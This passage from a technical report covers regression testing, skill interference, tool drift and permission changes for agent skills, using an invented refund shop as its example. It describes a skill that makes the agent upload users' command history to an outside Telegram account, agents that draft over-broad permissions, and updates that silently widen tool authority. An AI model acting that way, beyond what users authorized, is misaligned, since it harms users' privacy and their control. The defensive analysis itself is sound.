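| Action | An agent in a sandbox ran the command or used the file | 0.23 | The agent calls the exchange-rate tool |
| Final result | People who didn't know the version judged the finished work correct | 0.10 | The customer receives the right amount |

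A gain of 0.41 means that 41 more answers in every 100 followed the rule. The levels involved different models and partly different tasks, so the table doesn't show how many of the same successes remain at each level. On the 36 tasks that allowed a direct comparison, final correctness rose by less than the rate of required actions, but the difference could be due to chance. The strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the required action 19 percentage points more often. Its judged correctness rose by six points, but this result is also uncertain because the margin of error included zero.

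A prediction of "better compliance" could therefore hold for the answers but fail for anything a customer would notice. The level of the prediction also affects what the reviser has to decide in advance. The shop can use the run log alone to test whether the agent calls the exchange-rate tool, but to test whether the customer receives the right amount, it still has to choose between the exchange rates of the purchase day and the refund day. Until it does, the test must accept either amount.

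The gains also depend on how the rule reaches the model. The sandbox figure of 0.23 comes from tests in which the skill's full text was already in the context. When the agents had to decide whether to open the skill, the average gain fell to 0.12. Even after the rule appeared in their context, Sonnet took the required action in only 88% of runs and Qwen 3.5-27B in 61%. A reviser should run the test with the loading method that the live agent uses.

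The content of the old skill matters even more. If the required command or path was new to the skill, compliance in single answers rose by 0.51 to 0.66, depending on the model. If the old version had already mentioned it, the gain averaged 0.08. Many of those edits restated a rule, for example by moving it from a table to a list, and the agents were already following it more than half the time. The reviser can check whether the parent version already mentions the command or path before predicting a large benefit.

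All of these tests used requests that needed the rule. To find out how common such requests are, Wang and colleagues examined later code changes in the area each skill covered. They estimate that about 25% needed the added rule, though the true figure could be from 14% to 40%. If the rule does nothing for the rest, the average gain per request falls to about 0.10 for single answers, 0.06 for actions, and 0.025 for final results.

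### Scoring the refund prediction

The invented shop now runs version 8 on its 100 stored orders. Version 7 passed 80 of them. The record lists ten orders that version 8 should fix and four that it might break.

| Orders | Version 8 passes | Version 8 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures listed as fixes | 8 | 2 |
| 10 other failures of version 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 passes listed as at risk | 3 | 1 |
| 76 other passes of version 7 | 72 | 4 |
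| All 100 | 87 | 13 |

Version 8 fixes 12 orders and breaks five, so the total is 80 + 12 − 5 = 87. The scores for the two lists are:

| List | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| Regressions | 1 of 4, or 25% | 1 of 5, or 20% |

The list of fixes is less impressive when compared with chance. Version 8 fixed 12 of the 20 orders that version 7 had failed, so ten orders drawn at random from those 20 would have had an expected precision of 60%. The list of regressions did better against chance. Version 8 broke only five of the 80 orders that had passed, so random picks would have been right about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for the list. But that 25% comes from one correct prediction, and a single different result could have made it zero or doubled it.

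The total of 87 falls within the predicted range of 86 to 90, but the lists missed four fixes and four regressions and included two fixes that failed. Predicting only a total would have made the reviser's understanding of the edit look better than it was, because the net gain of seven came from 17 orders whose results changed, some of them perhaps by chance. The shop should keep the original lists, including their errors, beside the observed ones. The four unexpected regressions are the most useful part of the result because they show where the reviser misunderstood the edit.

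The stored orders may also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose version 7's 20 failures are all the foreign-currency orders in the set, and the shop collected extra ones to study the problem. Only two in 100 live refunds involve a foreign currency. Version 8 fixes 60% of foreign-currency orders, which adds about one correct refund per 100 live refunds. It also breaks five of the 80 dollar orders, which at the same rate means about six fewer correct refunds per 100. Version 7 would get 98 of every 100 live refunds right and version 8 about 93, despite its better score on the stored orders. The shop could find this out before release by weighting the two kinds of order by their share of live refunds. Otherwise it would learn this only from the 30-day check, after customers with ordinary dollar orders had received the wrong amount.

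## Possible regressions and how to test for them

Version 8 of the invented refund skill passes 87 of the shop's 100 stored orders, up from 80 for version 7. These totals don't show that five orders that passed under version 7 now fail. The reviser had expected only one of those failures, and agents that revise harnesses are no better at predicting what their edits will break. The shop therefore has to test for regressions and record what the tests could have missed.

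### What an average hides

On a fixed set of test cases, the change in pass rate is the number of cases fixed minus the number broken, divided by the total. Version 8 fixed 12 of the 100 cases and broke 5, so the pass rate rose by seven percentage points. It would have risen by the same amount if the revision had fixed seven cases and broken none, or if it had fixed all 20 of version 7's failures and broken 13 cases that used to pass.

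In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted both the gains and the losses when agents received a library of skills. They used 94 difficult questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks, with three combinations of model and harness: MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each combination attempted every task without skills and with each of three libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. The study compares skills with no skills, not a new version with an old one, but gains and losses can be counted the same way in both cases.

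Across the 18 comparisons, the libraries fixed 553 failures and broke 324 tasks that the agent had solved without them, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains. In every comparison, the library broke at least one task. On the spreadsheet tasks, one of MiniMax's libraries fixed 45 and broke 41, so the pass rate rose by one percentage point although more than a fifth of the results changed.

The two counts also help a maintainer decide what to work on. On the Treasury questions, Claude's three libraries fixed 10, 11 and 12 tasks and broke 2, 4 and 7 respectively. The library with the most fixes had the smallest net gain, at five tasks. Its maintainer would probably improve it more by finding out what broke those seven tasks than by adding more instructions.

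Some of these changes must be chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per condition. Others were grading errors, which accounted for 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions. In one case, the agent filled nine cells with a correct formula, but the grading program couldn't calculate one of the formula's functions and marked all nine wrong. A reviewer should open a few of the regressed cases before blaming the revision.

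### How a skill breaks a task that used to work

To find the causes, Tank and Nama compared the run logs for all 81 regressions on the Treasury questions. One person assigned the labels, so the counts are approximate.

In 59 of the 81 cases, the agent opened a skill and then read the wrong input. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, the agent read 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With a skill for navigating the documents, it read 949 instead of 549 for 1934, subtracted correctly, and answered 542.

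Another 14 regressions occurred even though the agent never opened a skill. The skill descriptions in its context can change an answer on their own. Claude correctly calculated an average customs-duty rate as 37.7% without skills, but answered 38.8% with each of the three libraries installed. Tank and Nama trace the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. The descriptions helped more often than they hurt. On the spreadsheet tasks, most of the fixes for MiniMax and GPT-5.4-mini also came in runs that opened no skill.

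A skill's procedure can also lead the agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made on its own answer. Three regressions involved a missing check, but each also involved a misread input. In the clearest example, the correct answer was an absolute change of 4.815%, but the agent with skills answered −4.816%. Tank and Nama classified even that case as a misread input, so the evidence for this mechanism is weak.

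A reviser can use these causes to list particular regressions. If a revision changes a skill's description, the tests should include tasks unrelated to the skill. If it changes how the agent finds data, the tests should include cases where a similar but wrong figure is close to the right one. Version 8 makes the agent compare two currencies on every order, so a dollar order that mentions euros in its notes would be a good test.

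### Tests that outlive the revision

People who write new tests for each revision tend to test what the revision was meant to change. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, describe a system that draws tests from a skill's past runs and reuses them for later revisions:

1. The system stores up to 64 past runs of each skill, both successes and failures.
2. A language model turns them into eight tests, each with a reworded version of a past task. An outcome test checks the answer, a trace test checks a step in the run log, and a negative test fails if the agent repeats a known mistake. The model also marks each test as critical or as a warning.
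3. The system runs every proposed revision on these tests. A program decides whether a test passes if it can. Otherwise, language models decide by a majority of five votes.
4. If all the tests pass, the system commits the revision. If more than half of the tests are critical ones that failed, it rejects the revision at once. In other cases the reviser gets a report of the failures and has up to three attempts at a repair.
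5. If any test still fails after that, the old version stays in place. Yi and colleagues call this a rollback, although the rejected revision never went live.

Trace tests can catch regressions that outcome tests miss. Suppose a revision improves how a search skill ranks passages but drops the step that removes duplicates. If the test searches return no duplicates, the answers stay the same and the outcome tests pass. A trace test that requires the missing step can detect the omission, and the reviser can then restore the step and keep the new ranking.

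Yi and colleagues added these tests to four existing methods of revising skills, on three benchmarks. In the 12 combinations, final accuracy on old tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points higher than without the tests, while accuracy on new tasks was 0.8 to 1.5 points lower. In the six combinations with a full breakdown, the system ultimately rejected only 12% of proposals. In one combination, removing the repair step doubled the rejections to 29% and lowered accuracy on new tasks by about three points.

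The tests have to stay fixed while the reviser repairs its work. Among repaired versions that the system admitted, 9% did worse on old tasks when the tests were frozen, 13% when the system drew fresh tests from past runs at each attempt, and 24% when it wrote tests with the candidate revision in view. Drawing new tests gives a failing revision another chance at an easier test, and a model that has read the revision may treat the revision's behavior as correct. Most admitted versions needed no repair, so the difference across all admitted versions is smaller, with 6.0% doing worse under frozen tests and 8.9% under tests fitted to the candidate.

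A test can also be contaminated if the agent sees the reviser's reasoning. *Science CUA* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) revises skills for operating scientific software and tests each candidate in a reset environment and a fresh session, without the earlier run, the diagnosis or the reason for the edit. An agent that had this material might pass because it already knew about the fix, even if the skill didn't explain it.

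Tests drawn from history can also preserve old mistakes. When Yi and colleagues planted wrong outputs in the records of 60 skills as if someone had verified them, the resulting tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. A rule that retires a test once it contradicts a known correct answer cut this to 8%. In the invented shop, version 7's euro refunds passed its old tests, so a test drawn from those runs would require the dollar figure and reject version 8's correct refund.

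In an audit of 600 constructed revisions, half of them harmful, the tests missed 11% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 8% of the rest. They most often missed edits that narrowed a skill to the task that prompted the revision. Eighteen graduate students who judged such revisions were right 54.8% of the time without the tests and 84.6% with them.

### How much a passing result guarantees

Yi and colleagues also derive a limit on how much damage an accepted revision can do. They consider *n* old tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. A task is covered if passing the tests guarantees that its score doesn't fall, and coverage is the share of old tasks that are covered.

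A covered task loses nothing, by definition. An uncovered task can lose at most 1, if its score drops from 1 to 0. The total loss is therefore no greater than the number of uncovered tasks, and dividing by *n* gives

average loss ≤ 1 − coverage.

At 80% coverage, a revision could lose up to 20 points without failing a test. Version 7 passes 80 of the shop's 100 orders. If the 20 uncovered orders were all among those 80, a revision could pass every test and get only 60 orders right. The shop would need 99% coverage to rule out a loss of more than one point.

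The limit stays at 20 points over a series of revisions only if the same tasks remain covered. If two consecutive revisions each leave a different fifth of the tasks uncovered, the combined loss could reach 40 points. In Yi and colleagues' system, which rewrites its tests every 50 rounds, 78% of the groups of similar tasks that had a test at the start still had one at the end. Carrying over the critical tests raised this to 91%.

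The definition of a covered task is also hard to satisfy in practice. Yi and colleagues counted a task as covered if it was similar to one in the tests, and 86% of tasks qualified. An accepted revision lowered the score on 18% of uncovered tasks and 4% of covered ones. Under the definition, covered tasks should account for none of the total loss, but they accounted for 58% of it because there were far more of them.

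A corrected limit accounts for the chance *e* that a covered task regresses even though its test passes: 1 − coverage + *e* × coverage. Yi and colleagues measured *e* at 2.5% for tests judged by a program and 7% for tests judged by a language model. At 80% coverage, the limit rises from 20 points to 22 with program-judged tests and to about 26 with model-judged tests.

Actual losses were much smaller, since only about 6% of old tasks lost anything in a typical accepted revision. The comparison between 18% and 4% is more useful to an operator than the limit. It suggests that the tests protect similar tasks fairly well, although the covered tasks may have been safer for other reasons, such as being more common.

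### Skills that interfere with each other

A revision to one skill can pass all of that skill's tests and still break another skill. Yi and colleagues examined 180 cases in which two skills shared a helper program and both changed in the same round. With separate tests for each skill, at least one skill broke in 29% of cases. Adding a joint test of tasks that use the shared helper reduced this to 18%. With five connected skills, joint tests caught only about half of the interactions that the separate tests had missed.

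*When Skills Fail to Compose* tests skills that reside in a model's learned inputs. The pairs that interfered in a single call mostly worked when the model applied the two skills in separate calls, with average accuracy rising from less than 8% to at least 88%. If two of a shop's skills conflict, running them as separate steps may be a simpler fix than rewriting either one.

Replacing one skill in a working pair with an equally good one broke the pair. One model's median accuracy was 98.0% after it had learned to combine a skill with a particular partner, but accuracy fell to 12.7% with a different partner that did the same job just as well alone. Repairing a pair by training one skill to work with the other often ruined that skill for use alone, unless the training also included practice on its original task.

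Written instructions worked better than learned inputs, but skill combinations still need testing. The largest model received skills as short documents for 29 pairs of edits to a record. In 17 pairs, its accuracy when making both edits in one call came within ten points of its accuracy over two calls. In ten pairs, the skills still interfered with each other, including all six pairs in which the order of the edits mattered.

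Skills can also interfere with each other before the agent opens any of them, by making the right one harder to pick. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested skills in realistic settings. The Decoder reports that Claude loaded all the relevant skills in 49% of runs when they were readily available, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were present as well. Testing the revised skill alone would miss this effect, so the tests should run with everything the live agent has installed.

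### Skills and tools in a changing environment

A skill can start failing even if nobody has revised it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) studies skills for working with a code repository, which go stale when a new version of the repository is released. There may be no error log to prompt a repair. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that the benchmark covers 1,158 skills and 105 releases across 57 repositories. The best of six agents scored 69.7% at updating the stale skills, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

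Reusing old workflows can hurt an agent's performance in a new environment even when that environment is no harder. *SKILL.nb* (2026) moved 180 web tasks from version 15 of GitLab, a site for managing code, to versions 16 and 18.9. Agents that started fresh did better on the newer versions, but agents that reused workflows learned on version 15 did worse, by 11 to 14 points according to *Experience Rot* (2026).

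The drop in performance also depends on the kind of change. In *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), web agents with learned skills succeeded on 41.0% of tasks in the base environment, 35.2% after changes to what the agents perceived, and 18.7% after changes to which actions they could carry out. Newer models still have this problem. *SWE-Shift* (2026) changed a tool, its schema, an authorization or a session protocol while coding agents were working, and all 17 systems scored zero, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

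A good test for staleness needs both tasks that a change disrupts and tasks that should work exactly as before. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) pairs the two, then carries the revised skill into the next change to see whether errors persist. If the company behind the shop's exchange-rate tool changed its date format, the shop would need to test euro orders, which depend on the tool, and dollar orders, which don't.

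Tools change often enough to make regression testing a routine job. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 515 packaged MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

To measure how server changes affect agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model edit the code of 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the tools' original functions and stay compatible with existing calls. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 with the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds, a drop of 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 14.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 5%. Planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about a third. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions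 were among the most damaging changes, while removing tools or arguments made little difference.

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted a city name and returned trains for the whole city. An edit to the tool's description added that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. The station search was a valid call, and the city search would still have worked.

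The lower scores show that the tasks became harder with the edited tools, perhaps partly because the researchers had written the tasks around the originals. Old habits can't explain the scores, because these agents had no memory of the earlier tools. Liu and colleagues also found lower scores on real historical versions of 50 servers than on current ones, but some of that gap may come from features the older versions lacked. Whatever the cause, even a compatible change to a tool is a reason for an operator to rerun the skill's tests.

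### Testing without an answer key

Outcome tests require a known right answer, which most live work doesn't have. *SELFEVOSKILL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two runs of the same task, one with the skill and one without, starting from the same files and settings. A language model reads the two logs, judges whether the skill helped, hurt or made no difference, and identifies the passages responsible. The system edits those passages and repeats the comparison, up to five times.

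Before the first edit, the system also turns the task's explicit requirements, such as file names and column headings, into fixed checks. If an edited skill makes results worse or fails a check, the system restores the last accepted version. In one case, a skill for anonymizing papers rejected any redaction that left less than 80% of the text, although the task required only 60%. The comparison revealed this rule, and the score rose from zero to full marks after the edit.

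On 89 tasks, the revised skills averaged 73.9%, compared with 56.7% for the benchmark's own skills and 40.9% with no skill. Each figure uses the better of two attempts, which raises all three. A more serious limitation for detecting regressions is that the system revised each skill for a single task and then scored it on that task, so the results don't measure whether the skill still worked on other tasks.

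Including a run without the skill seems to be useful. In a separate test with GLM-5.2, the average was 64.0% when one run had the skill and the other didn't, and 59.4% when both had it. When both runs have the same setup, the system can mistake random variation for an effect of the skill's text.

The invented shop could adapt the idea by running versions 7 and 8 on last week's orders in a test copy of its payment system. For a customer who paid in dollars, both versions should refund the same amount. A person would need to review any difference, but nobody has to work out the correct refunds beforehand. The comparison can't find an error that both versions make, and is less useful for euro orders, where the amounts are supposed to differ.

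### Whether 12 fixes and five regressions settle the matter

Version 8 changed the result on 17 of the 100 stored orders. Suppose it were no better or worse than version 7, so that each changed order was equally likely to be a fix or a regression. The other 83 orders favor neither version and drop out of the calculation. The chance of five or fewer regressions among 17 changes is then

(1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ = 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.072.

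In this calculation, called an exact sign test, the numbers in parentheses count the ways to choose zero to five orders from 17. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided value is twice the one-sided value, or about 0.14. This means that if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 100 orders aren't enough to tell whether version 8 is better.

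Tank and Nama used the same test. One library with 15 fixes and six regressions had a p-value of 0.078, and another with 12 fixes and seven regressions had 0.359. Only five of the 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. Three remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, all for Claude on spreadsheets.

A larger set of orders would help. If 200 orders produced 24 fixes and ten regressions, the same ratio as before, the p-value would be 0.024. Repeated runs also help by showing whether an order fails every time or only sometimes, but running one order ten times is not a substitute for running ten different orders.

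The shop can learn more from its existing orders by separating them by currency. If version 7's 20 failures are again the foreign-currency orders, the 12 fixes are all in foreign currencies and the five regressions are all in dollars. For foreign orders, 12 fixes and no regressions give a p-value of about 0.0005, which is strong evidence that version 8 helps. For dollar orders, no fixes and five regressions give a p-value of 0.06, which isn't conclusive but is a serious warning because nearly all live refunds are in dollars. The combined p-value of 0.14 hides this difference between the currencies.

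Even if version 8 had broken none of the 80 dollar orders, the true rate of broken orders could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the shop would need to test 299 dollar orders and find no regressions.

### The fields for regressions

The version record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests and tell when the results no longer apply. The entries below are invented.

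| Field | Entry for version 8 |
|---|---|
| Suite version | Refund tests, version 3, with a hash of the 100 orders and the grading program |
| Model and environment | Exact model and harness versions, permission settings, hashes of all installed skills and tool definitions |
| Compared with | Version 7, folder hash 91ab, under the same conditions |
| Repeats | One run per order for each version |
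| Cases fixed | 12 foreign-currency orders, with order numbers and run logs |
| Cases broken | Five dollar orders, one of them expected, with order numbers and run logs |
| Behavior to preserve | Correct dollar refunds and the check against the return rules |
| Not tested | Orders that also need the exchange skill; changes to the exchange-rate tool |
| Rollback condition | Restore version 7 after two wrong dollar refunds among the first 500 |

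The test suite needs its own version number because the shop will add to it. The five broken orders should go in the next version of the suite, marked as critical. After that, the shop can't fairly compare a later revision's score with version 8's 87 unless it also reruns version 8 on the new suite.

The shop should set the rollback condition before release, because people may try to explain a failure away once it has happened. If version 8 fails on dollar orders at the rate seen in the tests, five in 80, it would meet this condition after about 32 dollar refunds on average, provided someone compares each refund amount with the order.

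## Changes in permissions

The regression tests compare the refunds that versions 7 and 8 of the invented skill produce, but not what the agent can access while producing them. Version 8 could get every refund right and still send data to a company the shop never agreed to deal with. A version record therefore needs a separate entry for permissions that covers several things that can change independently.

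### Declared, granted and used permissions

Declared permissions are those an author lists in a skill's header. Granted permissions are the actions that the harness and the systems it connects to allow. Used permissions are those the agent uses when it follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts.

The Agent Skills format has a field, allowed-tools, for approving tools in advance. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the field skips the permission prompts for the listed tools during the turn that invokes the skill, and every other tool remains callable under the user's normal settings. Deleting a tool from the list therefore doesn't stop the agent from using it, though the agent may have to ask first. A separate Claude Code field, disallowed-tools, removes tools while the skill is active.

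Because allowed-tools removes permission prompts, editing it changes what the harness grants as well as what the author declares. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way.

Permissions can also widen without anyone editing a skill. If a user approves a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic, the rule then applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. Deleting one word from a rule can widen permissions further. For example, "Bash(git log *)" allows only "git log" commands, but without "log" it allows every Git command. Neither change would alter the hash of the skill folder, so the version record also needs a hash of the settings.

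Whether a user has authorized a skill's actions depends on the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that tracks a user's focused work sessions and graphs them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with network settings and traces of the user's command history. A user who asks only for last week's graph hasn't authorized that upload. The same upload might be legitimate if the user had asked to share the report.

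SkillScope counts an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the agent can complete the task without it. To test the second condition, the system replays the task with the action removed. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 of 68,312 public skills and confirmed them in 6,590, almost 10% of the total. The system wrote the test tasks itself, so the figure doesn't show how often real users trigger excessive actions.

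A record should give the difference between the parent and the new version for each kind of permission:

| Kind | Where to look | How to find the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Skill header | Compare the two lists |
| Granted | Harness settings, sandbox rules, accounts in connected systems | Compare the settings in force for each version |
| Used | Instructions, scripts and run logs | Scan both folders, then run both versions on the same tasks and compare their actions |

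Some permissions also include others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill able to write files can change the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and so affect sessions that never use the skill. It uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what a user approved and what the skill can do when it runs. A record that lists only "may write files" would not show whether the skill can change CLAUDE.md, so records should name the folders the skill can write to.

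### Why the declared list isn't enough

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared the declarations of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces with the skills' contents. A language model read each skill's folder and inferred what the skill could do. Half the skills could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could read credentials such as passwords or access keys.

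Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Of those lists, 457 left out something the skill could do, another 147 left out nothing but included tools the skill didn't seem to need, and only 166 matched the skill. Authors most often left out shell commands and network access. The comparison excluded reading credentials because the format has no term for it.

In older systems such as phone apps and browser extensions, researchers usually found the opposite error, with developers requesting more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, because a phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, while a skill can use any tool the session allows. An omission misleads the reviewer but leaves the prompts in place, whereas an unnecessary entry removes prompts.

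Pandey works at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The scanner infers capabilities from text. It flagged half the skills as able to reach a shell, but only about one in 12 used one during a trial run. The scan probably includes some capabilities the agent never needs, and a single trial misses many that it would use on other tasks, so a reviewer needs both the scan and the trial results.

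The reviser's stated reason can't replace this comparison either. *How Agent Skills Evolve* examined 876 commits that developers made to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of them and more after 12.5%. A second reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Each scanner reported no change after the rest. Scanners can miss real improvements, such as a clearer warning, but the words "improves security" in a version record don't establish that the agent can do less.

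An agent that revises a skill may also draft the declaration. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites earlier tests in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't, and in which models gave their helper agents too much access to files. The record should therefore keep the agent's draft as a declared field and show the computed difference next to it.

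### A compatible update can add authority

An agent can gain authority without any change to its skills or settings if a vendor changes what an approved tool accepts. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added a third argument, "shell", which could be any string.

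The shell is the program that interprets a command. Suppose a user had approved the tool under a policy that was written for one shell and allowed only certain commands. After the update, the agent could choose a different shell, and the policy would no longer determine what could run.

Programmers would call this update backward compatible, because every call that worked before still works. That is a useful promise to the agent's developer, who doesn't have to change anything. But it concerns only the old calls, and the extra authority comes from the new ones. The two properties can occur in any combination:

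| Change to a tool | Do old calls still work? | Does the agent gain authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional choice of shell | Yes | Yes |
| Accept fields the schema doesn't name | Yes | Yes |
| Add a required destination for the output | No | Yes |
| Require a field that used to be optional | No | No |
| Rewrite only the description | Yes | Not through the schema |

A version record that contains only "backward compatible" therefore doesn't show whether permissions changed. A version number doesn't show this either, because a developer following the usual scheme would count the new shell argument as a minor update.

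### Non-amplification as set inclusion

A new argument matters more if it is what Ameur and colleagues call authority-bearing, meaning that its value can change the target of an action, where data goes, whose account the tool uses, or how a command runs. Arguments that specify a shell, a destination address or a target project are authority-bearing, but one that limits the number of search results is not.

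Their condition compares the values these arguments can take before and after an update. Let S be the old schema and S′ the new one. Calls(S) is the set of calls that the old schema accepts, and authority(S) is the set of combinations of authority-bearing values that those calls can contain. Backward compatibility means

calls(S) ⊆ calls(S′),

so the new schema accepts everything the old one did. Non-amplification means

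authority(S′) ⊆ authority(S),

so the new schema allows no authority-bearing combination that the old one ruled out. The inclusions run in opposite directions, which is why a test for one can't stand in for the other.

In the Desktop Commander case, the old schema had no shell argument, so the only possible value was "the server decides". The new schema also allows any string. The new set of values isn't contained in the old one, so the update fails the condition.

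An omitted argument counts as having the schema's default value or, if there is no default, the value "the server decides". Changing a default can therefore widen authority even if the list of arguments stays the same, as when GitHub changed the repository tool's default visibility.

The condition covers combinations of arguments because checking each argument separately can miss a widening of permissions. Suppose a tool requires either a file's identifier or its full path, so the agent can already omit either one if it provides the other. If an update drops this requirement, neither argument gains a new allowed value, but the agent can now omit both and leave the choice of file to the server.

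### When to ask again

SchemaCaps turns the condition into a rule for keeping or suspending an approval. When a server publishes a new definition, the client works through these checks:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend its tools and ask. Also ask if someone has relabeled an approved argument as harmless.
2. If the server no longer marks a tool as read-only, or newly marks it as destructive, ask.
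3. If the input schema is identical, keep the approval, even if the description has changed.
4. If software can't compare the schemas reliably, ask.
5. Compare every argument that the user hasn't marked as harmless. Ask if any of them can take a new value, if its default has changed, or if the tool now accepts unnamed fields.
6. Otherwise, keep the approval, attach it to the new schema, and save a signed receipt.

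After a suspension, the user can approve the new version, refuse it, or approve it with a tighter policy. In the Desktop Commander case, the tighter policy might allow only the original shell.

The rule treats every argument as authority-bearing unless the user has marked it as harmless. Ameur and colleagues also tried using argument names to guess which arguments carried authority. According to human labels, 75% of the flagged arguments did carry authority, but this method found at most 60% of all the arguments that did. One of the arguments it missed set how a tool would run.

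The rule's treatment of unnamed fields prevents a server from widening a tool's permissions in two steps. The server could first start accepting any extra field and later name one of those fields, such as a forwarding address. The second update wouldn't seem to add anything, because the tool already accepted the field, so the rule requires approval at the first step.

A computer-checked proof shows that a series of silently accepted updates can't widen permissions if each comparison is correct. The comparisons themselves were checked by testing. On a set of 600 artificial changes, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of the 330 that added authority. In most of these 27, the server had removed a field that had been required or had a default, which let it choose the value itself. The corrected rule accepted none of them, nor any of the 333 authority-adding changes in a second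 set.

### The pilot on 39 servers

Ameur and colleagues then applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each sampled release with the next and found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened at least one argument or let the tool accept unnamed fields.

Most of those 412 were probably harmless, since the count includes cases such as a larger limit on search results. Human labelers found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument that carried authority. This suggests that about one in eight compatible changes gave the agent a meaningful new choice.

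The pilot also counted how often each rule would ask a user to approve an existing tool again:

| Rule | When it asks | Questions | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | An old call may fail | 617 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | The schema may allow new authority | 645 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema | The schema changes at all | 1,197 | 0 |
| Pin the whole definition | The schema, description or title changes | 2,004 | 0 |

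Every rule would also ask about 907 newly added tools.

SchemaCaps requests review only 28 more times than the compatibility rule, but for largely different changes. It accepts without review 394 of the 617 changes that the compatibility rule would flag, typically because they break old calls without adding authority. Someone who now reviews only breaking changes could switch to SchemaCaps with almost no extra work.

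The corpus is small and uneven. Third-party servers produced 605 of the 645 questions but accounted for well under half of the releases. Of the 84 changes that the name-based guesses flagged, 62 came from two servers, one of which added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The sample included the official servers and popular third-party ones that run on the user's machine, but no remote servers. The sample is enough to establish that compatible widenings happen in real software, but not to estimate how common they are overall.

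The rule also can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if the schema stays the same. In a staged test, no rule in the table, including full pinning, detected such a change. A real example occurred between the two releases of a Git server that Kim and Kang compared. The operator therefore still needs a hash of the program or, for a remote tool, repeated test calls.

SchemaCaps also ignores descriptions by design, although a new description can change how the model uses a tool. When only a description changes, the operator can keep the approval but should still record the new text and rerun the regression tests.

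Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight clients and scanners. By default, most silently accept any new definition, which is less strict than even the compatibility rule. The researchers found none that asks for approval again when a schema widens, though they couldn't determine how Claude Desktop or Cursor behaves. The code editor VS Code ties an approval to an identifier based on the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema widens. Vercel's software kit can report that a definition has changed, but only if the developer turns the feature on. One scanner had hashed only the description, so it missed the widened schema. Web browsers already follow the stricter practice for extensions, disabling one if an update adds a permission.

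### Capability lists and verification levels

SchemaCaps covers tools because they have schemas that software can compare. A skill's instructions don't, so a revised skill needs some other statement of what it may do. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a signed list of capabilities drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Each entry names a kind of action and its target:

| Capability | What it covers |
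|---|---|
| net.egress(host) | Network access to one host |
| fs.read(path) | Reading files in one location |
| fs.write.rev(path) | File changes the harness can undo |
| fs.write.irrev(path) | File changes it can't undo, such as deletions |
| tool.invoke(name) | Calling one tool |
| spawn.proc(cmd) | Starting another program |
| publish(channel) | Posting to an outside channel |
| pay(token, amount) | Transferring money or another asset |
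| mutate.schema(target) | Changing the structure of a database or configuration |

Software can compare two such lists as sets. Any entry that appears only in the new list is a request for additional permission. Unlike allowed-tools, the list is also meant to restrict the agent, but the proposal is inconsistent about whether an action missing from the list is blocked or sent for approval. An operator adopting the scheme would have to choose, and blocking is safer for a skill that runs unattended.

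A list still contains only what its author claims. Metere therefore adds a verification level, which determines when the agent needs approval for an action it can't undo:

| Level | What supports the list | When an irreversible action needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | If the action is outside the list |
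| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents instructed to be destructive | If the action is outside the list |
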